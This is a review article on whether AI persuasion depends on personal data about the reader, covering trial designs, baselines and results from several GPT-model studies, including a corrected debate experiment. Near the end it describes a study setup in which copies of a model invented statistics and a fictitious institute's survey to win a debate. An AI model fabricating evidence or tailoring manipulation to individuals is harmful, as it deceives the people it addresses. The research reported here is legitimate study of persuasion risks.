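# Audience modelling and personalization in AI persuasion, and whether they can be separated from tutoring and explanation

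## What audience modelling is and how its effect is measured

Audience modelling means forming and using any estimate of what the person addressed knows, believes, wants or is like. People do it in ordinary conversation, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Personalization, a narrower term, means changing a message because of information about the individual recipient. Language models can shift people's opinions, and one suspected reason is that they adapt to the person they are addressing. Good tutors also adapt to their students. Addressing concerns about AI persuasion therefore requires knowing how much of the effect depends on information about the individual, and whether a model that stopped using such information to persuade could still teach and explain well.

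Suppose a retired nurse, aged 74, uses a chatbot that has her age and former job on file. On Monday the chatbot argues for merging two local hospitals. It starts with unfilled night shifts, because a former nurse is likely to care about staffing. On Tuesday she asks about apixaban, a blood thinner her doctor has prescribed in place of warfarin, the older drug she gave to patients for decades. The chatbot skips explaining what blood thinners are for, compares the new drug with warfarin, and corrects her belief that she will need regular blood tests to adjust the dose. It used her former job on Monday to choose the argument most likely to persuade her, and on Tuesday to decide what it could leave out of the explanation.

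### Four kinds of information about a person

Some of the information a model uses about its audience is supplied directly, as attributes in a profile or prompt. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used ten such attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. They chose attributes that earlier research had used and that campaigns can find in real voter databases. Personalization based on stable attributes like these is called trait-based targeting. Teeny and Matz objected that simple demographics provide little to work with and that richer psychological characteristics would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes,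 and that campaigns can obtain this information.

A model may also infer traits and states of mind that nobody told it about, and deleting the nurse's file would not prevent this. Even if she never mentions her job, writing "PRN" for "as needed" is a clue to it. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes systems that keep explicit, revisable hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals, emotions and knowledge, based on the user's behaviour.

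The model can also be responsive, meaning that it adapts to the last thing she said. If she objects that no bus runs to the other hospital, it can talk about buses without any information about who she is.

Lastly, a model may use what a person knows and misunderstands. A tutor's running estimate of this is called a learner model. The knowledge that two speakers share, and know they share, is called their common ground. A persuader can use the same estimate as a tutor to find gaps in a person's knowledge where a weak argument is likely to go unchallenged.

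These kinds overlap in practice. "I was a nurse for forty years" is both an attribute of the speaker and something the speaker has just said. Experiments mix them too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested several forms of personalization. The simplest gave the model a participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, which is much closer to a stated objection than to a trait. Two studies of "personalization" may therefore have varied quite different things.

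The terminology is confusing. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*, a review of health campaigns, uses "targeting" for messages to a subgroup and "tailoring" for messages to one individual. It reserves "personalization" for one of tailoring's three mechanisms, alongside feedback and content matching. It is still useful to distinguish changing a message's setting from changing its content. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) studied contextualization, which puts a message in a setting that is meaningful to the reader. Its assistant, built on GPT-5.4, drew analogies from each person's work or hobbies but used the same underlying arguments for everyone. Explaining apixaban to a nurse through a story about a hospital ward would be contextualization. Leaving out what the nurse already knows would change the content, and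 a study of one may be a poor guide to the other.

### Three senses of "separable"

Persuasion is separable *in effect* from information about the individual if it still works without that information. To test this, an experimenter has a model argue for the merger with many people, gives it a file on only some of them, and compares how far opinions move in the two groups.

Audience modelling is separable *in use* if a model can use information about its user for explanation but not for persuasion. The model could then use the nurse's job on Tuesday, when it explains, but not on Monday, when it persuades. One way to do this is to apply blinding to persuasive tasks only. Blinding is any method that keeps a model from seeing or using facts about its user. But someone has to tell the two kinds of task apart, and many real tasks are both. *Development of Motivate4Change Using the Intervention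 Mapping Protocol* describes a programme for heart-failure patients that fits its information to what each patient knows and to problematic beliefs about medication. The programme explains the drugs so that patients will take them. If the nurse says she would rather go back on warfarin, a good answer will also both explain and argue.

Separability *in mechanism* concerns how the model works internally. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and some pattern in them may represent "this reader is a clinician". If persuading and explaining both use that pattern, deleting it damages both, but if they use different patterns, an engineer might be able to delete the one used for persuasion and leave explanation intact.

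Answering yes in one sense doesn't settle the others. If trials found that the merger argument works just as well without the file, that wouldn't show that a model with the file will ignore it when told to. The finding would also cover only the information that the experimenters removed, since a model that lacks her age and job can still answer the objection she just typed.

Suppose instead that a model follows the rule perfectly and never uses her job to persuade. It might still have a single shared pattern and ignore it at a later step, much as a doctor who knows a patient's income can leave it out of a diagnosis. Two separate patterns wouldn't guarantee that the rule works either, because the model might rebuild the missing estimate from her next message, or engineers might not find a reliable way to suppress the right pattern.

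The senses are connected when we assess how useful a rule would be. If persuasion works just as well without personal information, a ban could eliminate personalized persuasion without making people any harder to persuade.

### How a persuasion trial works

The trials that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025 follow the standard pattern. They recruited UK adults and used 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta. Each participant drew a political issue at random, rated it on three items from 0 to 100, and briefly explained why. The treatment group then talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, both groups answered the same items again. The effect, which persuasion researchers call attitude change, is the treatment group's average final opinion minus the control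 group's, in points.

Before-and-after scores need a control group because people's answers also change for reasons other than the message. They think harder the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Suppose the average score rises from 48 to 57 among people who received the message, and from 48 to 50 among people who didn't. The message is responsible for 7 points, not 9. Participants also need to be assigned to the groups at random. If they chose for themselves whether to talk with the model, those who did might be more open-minded to begin with, and researchers couldn't tell whether the conversation or the open-mindedness had changed their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in respects that nobody measured.

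An average of 7 points could mean that everyone moved 7 points, or that one person in ten moved 70 and the rest didn't move. The difference matters for personalization because, as Hackenburg and Margetts point out, microtargeting relies on different people responding differently to different messages. If the same argument for the merger were the best one for every reader, a model would gain nothing by knowing who the reader was.

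Persuasion can also change someone's opinion without changing what they do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, list three things that political persuasion might alter: views on a policy, feelings about the people on the other side, and behaviour such as voting. A change in one does not always come with a change in the others. For example, someone can lose ten points of confidence in a panel of experts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and still approve the budget it recommended. Yazan and colleagues therefore asked participants about their confidence in the panel and, separately, whether they would approve its budget.

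Many studies use an outcome that is easier to measure, perceived persuasiveness, which is a reader's rating of how convincing a message is. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had people rate political advertisements on a five-point scale. A high rating may be a result of agreement rather than a cause of it. The National Communication Association gives the example of smokers who already want to quit and may rate an anti-smoking message highly because they agree with it. Tailored messages raise a further problem, because the nurse may give a message about night shifts top marks for its relevance and still oppose the merger as firmly as before.

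Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 correlations between ratings and attitudes and argued that the link justifies using ratings to test campaign messages in advance. But a correlation across people need not hold across messages. Suppose three readers rate message A 60, 70 and 80 out of 100 and shift by 1, 3 and 5 points respectively, while three others rate message B 50, 60 and 70 and shift by 3, 5 and 7. Across all six readers, higher ratings tend to go with larger shifts, with a correlation of about 0.45. Yet message A has the higher average rating (70 against 60) and the smaller average shift (3 points against 5), so choosing by ratings would mean choosing the weaker message.

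Studies of personalization compare messages, so they are open to this error. Hackenburg and Margetts defended their work by noting that they had measured attitude change directly, while several studies cited against them had not. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. Ratings of persuasiveness are evidence of how a message comes across, but they can't replace measuring whether opinions changed.

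### The personalization gain and its comparison group

The personalization gain is the mean effect of tailored messages minus the mean effect of equally good generic ones. A generic message is written to persuade anyone, with no information about the recipient. If T, G and C are the average final opinions in the tailored, generic and control groups, the gain is (T − C) − (G − C), or T − G. The control group cancels out, but a trial still needs it to show whether a small gain adds to a large persuasive effect or to none.

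Some trials use a different baseline, the mismatched message, tailored to a kind of person the recipient is not. The choice can change the apparent result completely, as these invented figures show:

| Message | Effect against control (points) | Lead of the tailored message (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 6.0 | |
| Generic | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Mismatched | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Tailoring adds 0.3 points compared with the generic message, a twentieth of the total effect. It seems to add 2.0 points compared with the mismatched message, a third of the total, but 1.7 of those points come from the harm done by addressing the wrong person. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, warn that studies commonly confound the benefit of matching with the harm of mismatching. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) suggests that readers who sense that a message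 was meant for someone else may find it less relevant than a neutral appeal. A case for the merger written for young parents could therefore persuade the nurse less than a generic one.

Hackenburg and Margetts randomly assigned people to receive no message, a generic message, a message that GPT-4 had tailored to their real attributes, or one tailored to false attributes. The false-attribute message tested whether accuracy mattered, since tailoring might change a text's style in ways that help or hurt with any reader. It also reflects a real risk for a campaign with a stock of ready-made advertisements, which can send someone the wrong one. For separability in effect, however, the generic message is the right baseline, because a model without information about the nurse can simply write for the general public. Yazan and colleagues argue that experiments on AI persuasion should include an untailored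 assistant. Without one, an experiment can show that a personalized model persuades, but not whether the personalization contributed.

A fair test of personalization compares the tailored message with a generic one that is equally good. Hackenburg and Margetts used the same model to write both kinds, and asked each time for the most persuasive text possible in about 200 words. Comparing a tailored conversation with an untailored leaflet would not isolate the effect of personalization, because a conversation is also responsive. Argyle and colleagues, working with GPT-4 in May 2024, separated personalization from conversation by giving some people a generic message, some a microtargeted message, and others one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. They also had GPT-4o summarize each text's core argument in one sentence, to check that the conditions differed in presentation and not in substance.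 Hackenburg and colleagues randomized live dialogue and personalization separately.

Even a generic message relies on assumptions about its readers. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that writes arguments, begins by building an explicit model of its audience's positions, the beliefs behind them, and the values an argument would have to be reconciled with. It then plans which objections to rebut. It starts from the proposition and the side to be argued, and needs no data on any individual reader. The personalization gain therefore measures how much information about individuals adds to a general model of what people think, rather than the value of audience modelling as a whole. A system could anticipate its readers very well and still show a gain near zero.

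Small gains also require large trials to detect. If, again for illustration, final opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions, a trial needs roughly 900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.0-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 0.3-point difference would take about 39,000 per group. Argyle and colleagues describe their design as well powered for differences of 2 points or more. Such a trial can rule out a large personalization gain, but it would usually miss a gain of 0.3 points.

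## Trials of single messages written for one reader

In the simplest trials of personalization, a model receives some facts about a person and writes one message, which the person reads but cannot answer. Political leaflets, online advertisements and fundraising posts work the same way. Because the message can't adapt to the person's replies, these trials come close to isolating the effect of giving the model those facts.

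People tailored messages long before language models could, and the benefits were usually small. *Does Tailoring Matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled trials of printed health materials written for individuals and found a small average effect on health behaviour. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motivations. Simchon and colleagues report the average effect as a correlation of 0.17, so matching explained about 3% of the variation in responses. This may overstate the gain from personalization, because studies of matching often use a mismatched message as the baseline.

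*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin and colleagues, 2023) tested finished advertisements on one set of people and used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. Hackenburg and Margetts, who called this the most extensive evaluation to date, noted that targeting beat untargeted strategies only on some issues. Targeting on more than one attribute brought no further gain. The method relied on real people's measured responses to each advertisement, whereas a language model given only "female, 74, retired nurse" has to predict which argument will work without such data.

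### Personality matching in 2024

Two sets of studies published in early 2024 suggested that models guess well enough. Both used the Big Five, the standard scheme in personality psychology, which describes people by their openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total, using GPT-3 and a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The prompts were minimal, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first experiment, 120 people compared advertisements written for opposite ends of a trait and marked their preference on an 11-point scale. People who scored higher on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion leaned more towards the version written for the high end of that trait.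 Agreeableness made no significant difference. The pattern was the same in a repeat with 471 people, and it held when the researchers told participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

Results were less consistent for other products and topics. For sneakers, matching had an effect only for openness and extraversion. Appeals for climate action based on loyalty, fairness or authority worked better on people who shared that value, but those based on purity or care did not. Messages encouraging exercise showed no significant effect. Across all four studies, 30 of 33 effects pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

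Most of these effects are differences between readers, so they don't show that each reader responds best to the matching text. For example, extraverts might average 9 and introverts 7 on the 11-point scale, where 11 is the strongest preference for the extravert's advertisement. The matching effect would be 2 points, but both groups would prefer the extravert's advertisement. A campaign that sent introverts the introvert's version would then do worse than one that sent everyone the extravert's.

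Only the last of the studies by Matz and colleagues compared tailored text with generic text. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, identified each person's most extreme trait, and had ChatGPT use it to write that person one advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. Among the Rome advertisements people saw first, the tailored ones were rated 0.43 points higher than the generic ones on a seven-point scale, and people who saw them said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant. The researchers suggest that a trip offers more to personalize than a shoe.

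Elsewhere in the paper, matching also affected ratings more than the amounts people said they would pay. When 320 people each saw only one version of an iPhone advertisement and one climate speech, matching raised their ratings of both but had no detectable effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

Simchon and colleagues tested political advertisements on British participants and considered only one trait, openness. Two of their four studies, with 440 and 804 people, used real Facebook advertisements. A separate model scored how well each text would suit readers high in openness. Ratings fell as the distance between the reader's openness and the text's score grew, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08. The other two studies, each with about 800 people, used advertisements that language models had rewritten to suit high or low openness. The coefficient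 was −0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and −0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.057).

The paper extrapolates from these small effects that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. "Persuaded" means a simulated rating of the advertisement crossed the midpoint of a five-point scale. The studies did not measure whether participants changed their views on the issue, and they had no generic advertisement as a baseline.

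### The trial with GPT-4

The Hackenburg and Margetts trial included a generic message as a baseline and measured attitudes. It covered 8,587 people in the United States and four policy positions. GPT-4 wrote the messages live in July 2023. Nearly two-thirds of participants received a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 to choose arguments, tone and style to fit the person without mentioning the attributes, so that the tailoring would not be obvious. The figures below are effects relative to the control group, in percentage points.

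| Position argued on | Real attributes | Generic | False attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.226). They did significantly worse on China and NATO. They scored higher only on digital privacy, where messages tailored to false attributes did equally well, so the advantage probably didn't come from accurate information about the reader.

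The published difference and P value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.9 points for the average gain from personalization. The trial therefore counts against an average gain of more than about a point from this model and prompt, but a gain of half a point remains possible. The estimates for individual issues are much less certain. Only 16% of participants, or about 340 people per issue, saw a generic message, and the researchers asked for opinions only after the message, so they couldn't adjust for participants' initial views. For digital privacy, the interval calculated the same way includes gains of up to 4 points.

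Using more attributes didn't clearly help. Each additional attribute was associated with a rise of 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and messages built on nine attributes did no better than messages built on one. No single attribute, including party, worked better than the others. A problem Matz and colleagues had while preparing their last study may explain why extra attributes didn't clearly help. When they gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote one sentence for each trait and never combined them into a single appeal, so they went back to using one trait per person.

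Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than they persuaded younger people. Their effect did not differ significantly by gender, education, party, religion or political engagement, and one positive result in six comparisons is weak evidence.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading. GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or it may have represented each group's most common view accurately but applied it to every member, which would make the messages stereotyped and off-putting. In the hospital example from the previous section, a model told only that its reader is a retired nurse might write about staffing when she cares mainly about how far her husband has to travel for dialysis.

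### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, objected in a letter to the journal. Besides making the complaint about demographics described earlier, they argued that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had asked readers what sort of person would find the message compelling, and readers of truly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to answer someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

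That concession limits what the null result can show. If the tailored texts were hardly tailored, the trial is weak evidence about how well readers respond to tailoring, though it still measures what a campaign would have gained by giving GPT-4 a voter file and that prompt. The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests, since Hackenburg and Margetts denied having concluded that personalization doesn't work. They claimed that current models did not guarantee an advantage, and that getting one might take richer data and more elaborate methods. They had already written that their estimate might be a lower bound, because they had tried only one model and one style of prompt. They also noted that their participants leaned liberal and Democratic, and that OpenAI might have changed GPT-4 during the experiment.

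### Trials since 2024

Later work has mostly returned to tailoring messages to personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political advertisements in three studies. The targeted advertisements still had a persuasive advantage when they carried warnings. Telling people about targeting may therefore be a poor substitute for preventing it.

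Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested one-line advertisements for an invented phone on 400 people. The personality experiment first appeared in 2024 and used GPT-3.5. Among people who saw the model's advertisement for open personalities, those high in openness rated the product 4.14 out of 5 and the others 3.71. Their intention to buy was also higher. The advertisement for neurotic personalities showed no such benefit, and the readers it was meant for reported a slightly lower intention to buy (3.77 against 4.15, not significant). These comparisons are between different people reading the same text, so people high in openness may have given higher scores simply because they like new phones, whatever the advertisement said.

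A more informative study, *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026), examines why tailoring works for some topics and fails for others. It reports three experiments in China with 618 people, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first, the model wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Of the four combinations of topic and trait, only vaccination with conscientiousness showed a matching effect.

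The researchers then read the texts and found that tailoring had changed the substance as well as the style. The smartwatch message for less open readers described health data, calls and payments. The one for open readers called the watch "a timepiece of art" and included little about what it does. An open reader who wanted a heart-rate monitor would get a message that suited her personality but left out her main reason to buy.

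In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues told the model which core features every version had to mention and let only the presentation vary. Matching effects now appeared in nearly all combinations, and the significant ones were between 0.32 and 0.45 standard deviations. A third experiment extended the method to photography workshops, collectible toys, a music festival, disaster relief and bottled water, and found significant effects on 16 of 18 measures. Fixing the content did not enlarge every effect, since the one clear success in the first experiment had been larger, at 0.64 to 0.72. The first two experiments used different participants, so the improvement between them is not a randomized result.

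In the same experiments, readers in general preferred the festival message written for extraverts and the disaster-relief message written for agreeable people, apart from any effect of matching. The festival preference was 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, as large as the biggest matching effects in the paper. As in the invented example above, a quiet person might therefore respond better to the lively festival advertisement than to one written for quiet people. Xu and colleagues did not test a generic message, so they could not compare either version with a good text written for everyone.

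The two donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) did include generic messages, and they measured donations of real money. The first had 658 American participants and the second had 642. Each participant saw six short posts from real cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Posts were generic, tailored to the reader's real profile, or tailored to a false one. The profiles combined age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity into 24 types, so a "personalized" post addressed a type of person, such as an older, religious, right-leaning man.

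In the first study, truly personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic posts, and falsely personalized posts raised the least. In the second, truly personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, against 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. The lead over generic posts was significant but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent. Six charities on the same page also shared a fixed pot, so a tailored post may have drawn money from the other charities, which would not help a charity whose appeal appears alone.

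It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model. The second study reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first, and only the human posts were new. This time lay writers addressed people like themselves, with a bonus for the ten most effective posts. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* attributes the better result to that closer fit between writer and reader. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm that explanation because the effect of personalization on donations did not differ significantly between human and model posts.

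### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their comparison message, outcome, type of attribute and the strength of their generic text, and any of these might explain the conflict. The comparison message is the easiest to check, because some studies compared personalized messages with both generic and falsely personalized ones. In the second donation study, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts on a seven-point scale. Truly personalized posts scored 4.93, falsely personalized ones 4.55 and generic ones 4.94, so personalization appears to add 0.38 points over the false version and nothing over the generic one. The GPT-4 trial shows a similar pattern, with personalized messages 1.7 points ahead of falsely personalized ones and 1.4 points behind generic ones, although neither difference is significant by itself.

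The data do settle this point: the choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. The results from Simchon, Meguellati and Xu and their colleagues, and most of those from Matz and colleagues, are therefore evidence that mismatching and matching differ, and say little about the personalization gain. The direct comparisons with generic text are far fewer, and they still disagree:

| Trial | Writer of the tailored text | Attributes used | Outcome | Tailored minus generic |
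|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 | One to nine demographic and political | Policy attitude | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | GPT-3.5 | One personality trait | Rating; stated price | +0.43 points; +$117, both significant |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | GPT-3.5 | One personality trait | Rating; stated price | +0.17 points; +$5, neither significant |
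| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, first study | GPT-4.5 and people | Four demographic and political | Donation | No significant difference |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, second study | GPT-4.5 and people | Four demographic and political | Donation | +2.6% of the bonus, significant |

Differences in outcome measure don't fully explain these results. If tailoring only made messages feel relevant, ratings should rise without a change in behaviour. The second donation study found the reverse, with higher donations and no significant rise in rated persuasiveness for either the model's posts or the human ones. Tailoring also produced a gain for Rome and none for sneakers on the same outcome measures. Still, the one trial in the table that measured policy attitudes found no gain, and Argyle and colleagues likewise found that a microtargeted political message was not clearly more persuasive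 than a generic one. Tailoring might help to sell a holiday without changing opinions on NATO. Testing this would require measuring ratings, attitudes and behaviour for the same tailored and generic texts, which none of the trials in the table did.

The evidence on attributes rules out only the simplest version of Teeny and Matz's argument, that personality data always make a message more persuasive and demographic data never do. Using personality data produced no gain for sneakers, and the second donation study found a gain with messages that used demographics. Personality data could still help more on average. The trials in the table can't be used to test this, because the one that used personality also used different topics, prompts and outcomes from those that used demographics. A fair test would take one topic, write one message from personality data and another from demographic data,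 and compare both with the same generic message.

Hackenburg and Margetts asked GPT-4 for the most persuasive generic message it could write, whereas Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to "write a short ad". In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, the generic Rome advertisement has about 70 words, while the three tailored ones have roughly 95 to 120 and mention more things to do. Part of the $117 could be due to this extra length and detail.

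The smartwatch texts suggest how a strong generic message might beat a tailored one. A model with no information about the reader can use its best argument, while a model with a profile may pass over that argument for one that fits the profile. The GPT-4 trial looks consistent with this, because tailoring did worst on China and NATO, where the generic messages did best, but chance could produce the same pattern. If the generic group on one issue happened to contain more supporters of the policy, the generic message would look stronger and the gain from tailoring would look smaller. Four issues are too few to separate this artefact from a real effect.

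Generic messages have probably improved since those trials. In a second experiment with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues compared human-made advertisements with untargeted ones whose text came from newer models, including GPT-5. Participants preferred the AI versions 59.1% to 40.9%, although one of the researchers had first picked the models' best outputs. A tailored message from a model of that generation would be better written than GPT-3.5's were in 2023, but the generic message it was compared with would be better too. None of the trials in the table tested such a tailored message, because the newest model they used to write one was GPT-4.5.

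## Trials of conversations in which the model is given personal data

In a conversation, a model can return to a person's data after seeing how its first argument went. If a point about staffing doesn't persuade the nurse, a chatbot can look at her profile again and try another argument, which a hospital leaflet can't do. This could make personal data more useful than it was in single messages, but it could also make the data redundant, because her replies may reveal much of what the profile contains. A widely quoted debate experiment seemed to show that the data helps a great deal, until the researchers corrected its key comparison in September 2026.

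### The debate experiment

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one ten-minute written debate with either GPT-4 or another participant. They also randomly assigned whether the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, they prompted it to use it "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing.

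The debates covered 30 propositions on American political and social issues, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers sorted the propositions into three sets of ten by how strongly a separate sample of 60 people felt about them. They ran 50 debates for each combination of opponent, data access and proposition set, 600 in all.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would argue. The platform then assigned sides at random, so some people argued against their own view. Each participant had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. The researchers reversed the scale for people who had argued in favour, so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. For these people, a move from 4 to 3 counted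 as a move from 2 to 3.

Salvi and colleagues report their results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They estimated the odds that a person's final agreement with the opponent was above a given point on the scale, adjusting for the initial rating. They compared each group with people who had debated a human who had no access to their personal data.

| Opponent | Could see the person's data | People analysed | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P |
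|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 300 | Baseline | | |
| Human | Yes | 150 | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | No | 150 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 150 | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | <0.01 |

An 81.2% rise in odds is a smaller rise in probability. If 30% of people finished above the midpoint after debating a human without data, multiplying those odds by 1.812 would raise the share to about 44%, an increase of 14 people in every hundred. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which is the same estimate in another form (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). This figure excludes cases in which the two were equally persuasive, and 50% would mean no difference.

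The experiment compared opponents with one another and had no group that skipped the debate, which matters because arguing for a position can strengthen a person's belief in it. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with data, opinions tended to move towards the side that participants had argued. The advantage of GPT-4 with data was also less certain on the topics people felt most strongly about, at +64.2% with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%.

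### The correction of September 2026

The effect of giving GPT-4 personal data is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The table doesn't include this comparison, but both odds ratios have the same baseline, so dividing one by the other gives 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, an increase in the odds of about 49%.

The 2025 article reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced the P value to a calculation error. With the correct reference group, the difference is +48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalization, and they attribute the uncertainty to limited statistical power.

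The odds ratios published in 2025 already implied a gain of about 49%, so the correction mainly changes how much confidence that figure deserves. The estimate still favours a benefit. In the invented example, replacing the human with GPT-4 would raise the share of people above the midpoint from 30% to 34%, and giving GPT-4 the personal data would raise it to 44%. But the interval for that last step runs from just under 34% to about 54%. Neither step is statistically significant by itself, though the two combined are.

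Salvi and colleagues kept their claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. In their estimates, personal data seemed to help GPT-4 and slightly hurt human debaters, which fits the claim. However, the claim depends on the difference between two uncertain effects, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts that difference at the edge of significance (P ≈ 0.05). The human debaters also had only a few minutes to read a profile and write an argument.

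It is unclear how the data would have helped. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in style between the texts GPT-4 wrote with personal data and those it wrote without it. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues with different people. For example, a model could choose the argument most likely to matter to a young renter or a retired homeowner, but write to both in the same analytical tone.

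### How later papers read the 81.2%

The 81.2% figure compares a personalized AI with an unpersonalized human, so it combines the effect of replacing the human debater with an AI and the effect of giving the AI personal data. Some later papers have attributed all of it to the data. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), for example, describes language models as about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics.

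The same reading affected the design of an experiment in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026). The paper first describes the baseline correctly, as a human persuader without data. But when the researchers calculate their sample size, they treat the figure as an 81.2% increase in the *probability* of persuasion due to personalization. They convert the odds ratio into a standardized difference of 0.33, using d = ln(OR) × √3 / π, and get a required sample of about 731.

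The same formula gives 0.22 for 1.487, the ratio that isolates personalization. The required sample would then be more than twice as large, roughly 1,600, but the experiment had 835 participants. Dalmiere and colleagues could not have tested the personalization gain with a sample of any size, because every text their models wrote was personalized. Their participants read texts on ten political issues instead of holding conversations, and GPT-4's personalized texts moved attitudes no more than neutral ones did (d = −0.01).

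Later research on human opponents also helps interpret the 81.2%. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, which they attribute to the AI's rapid use of more information. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences per stage, and its human opponents wrote more. That limit may have kept GPT-4's advantage small when it had no personal data.

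### Personal data bundled with other changes

Timm and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o, a richer profile of each participant than Salvi and colleagues had used. The profile included age, gender, profession, education, the country where the person had lived longest, and Big Five personality scores from a ten-item questionnaire. Thirty-three people each had six interactions on different topics, such as limits on space tourism, for a total of 198 trials. Two of the interactions were short texts to read, one written by a person and one by the model. The other four were debates in which participants defended their own opinion.

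The model debated under four sets of instructions. In the first it only had to persuade, in the second it could invent statistics and sources, and in the third it used the person's profile. The fourth combined the profile with invented statistics and split the work among three copies of the model. The first copy suggested how to approach the person, the second invented statistics to fit, and the third wrote the reply. In a debate about social media with a teacher who valued free expression, the second copy invented a survey from a "Digital Safety Institute" in which 62% of users said moderation led to healthier discussion. The third copy used that figure to argue that moderation lets everyone be heard.

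This combined method moved people towards the model's side 51% of the time, compared with 32% for the texts written by people. The two conditions differ in at least four ways: the writer, the live exchange, the personal data and the false statistics. The three-part set-up may also have contributed. The result shows what someone willing to lie could achieve with a cheap model, but it provides very little evidence about how much the profile helped. Comparing the profile debate with the simple debate would isolate the profile's effect, but with 33 people, only a very large difference would be detectable.

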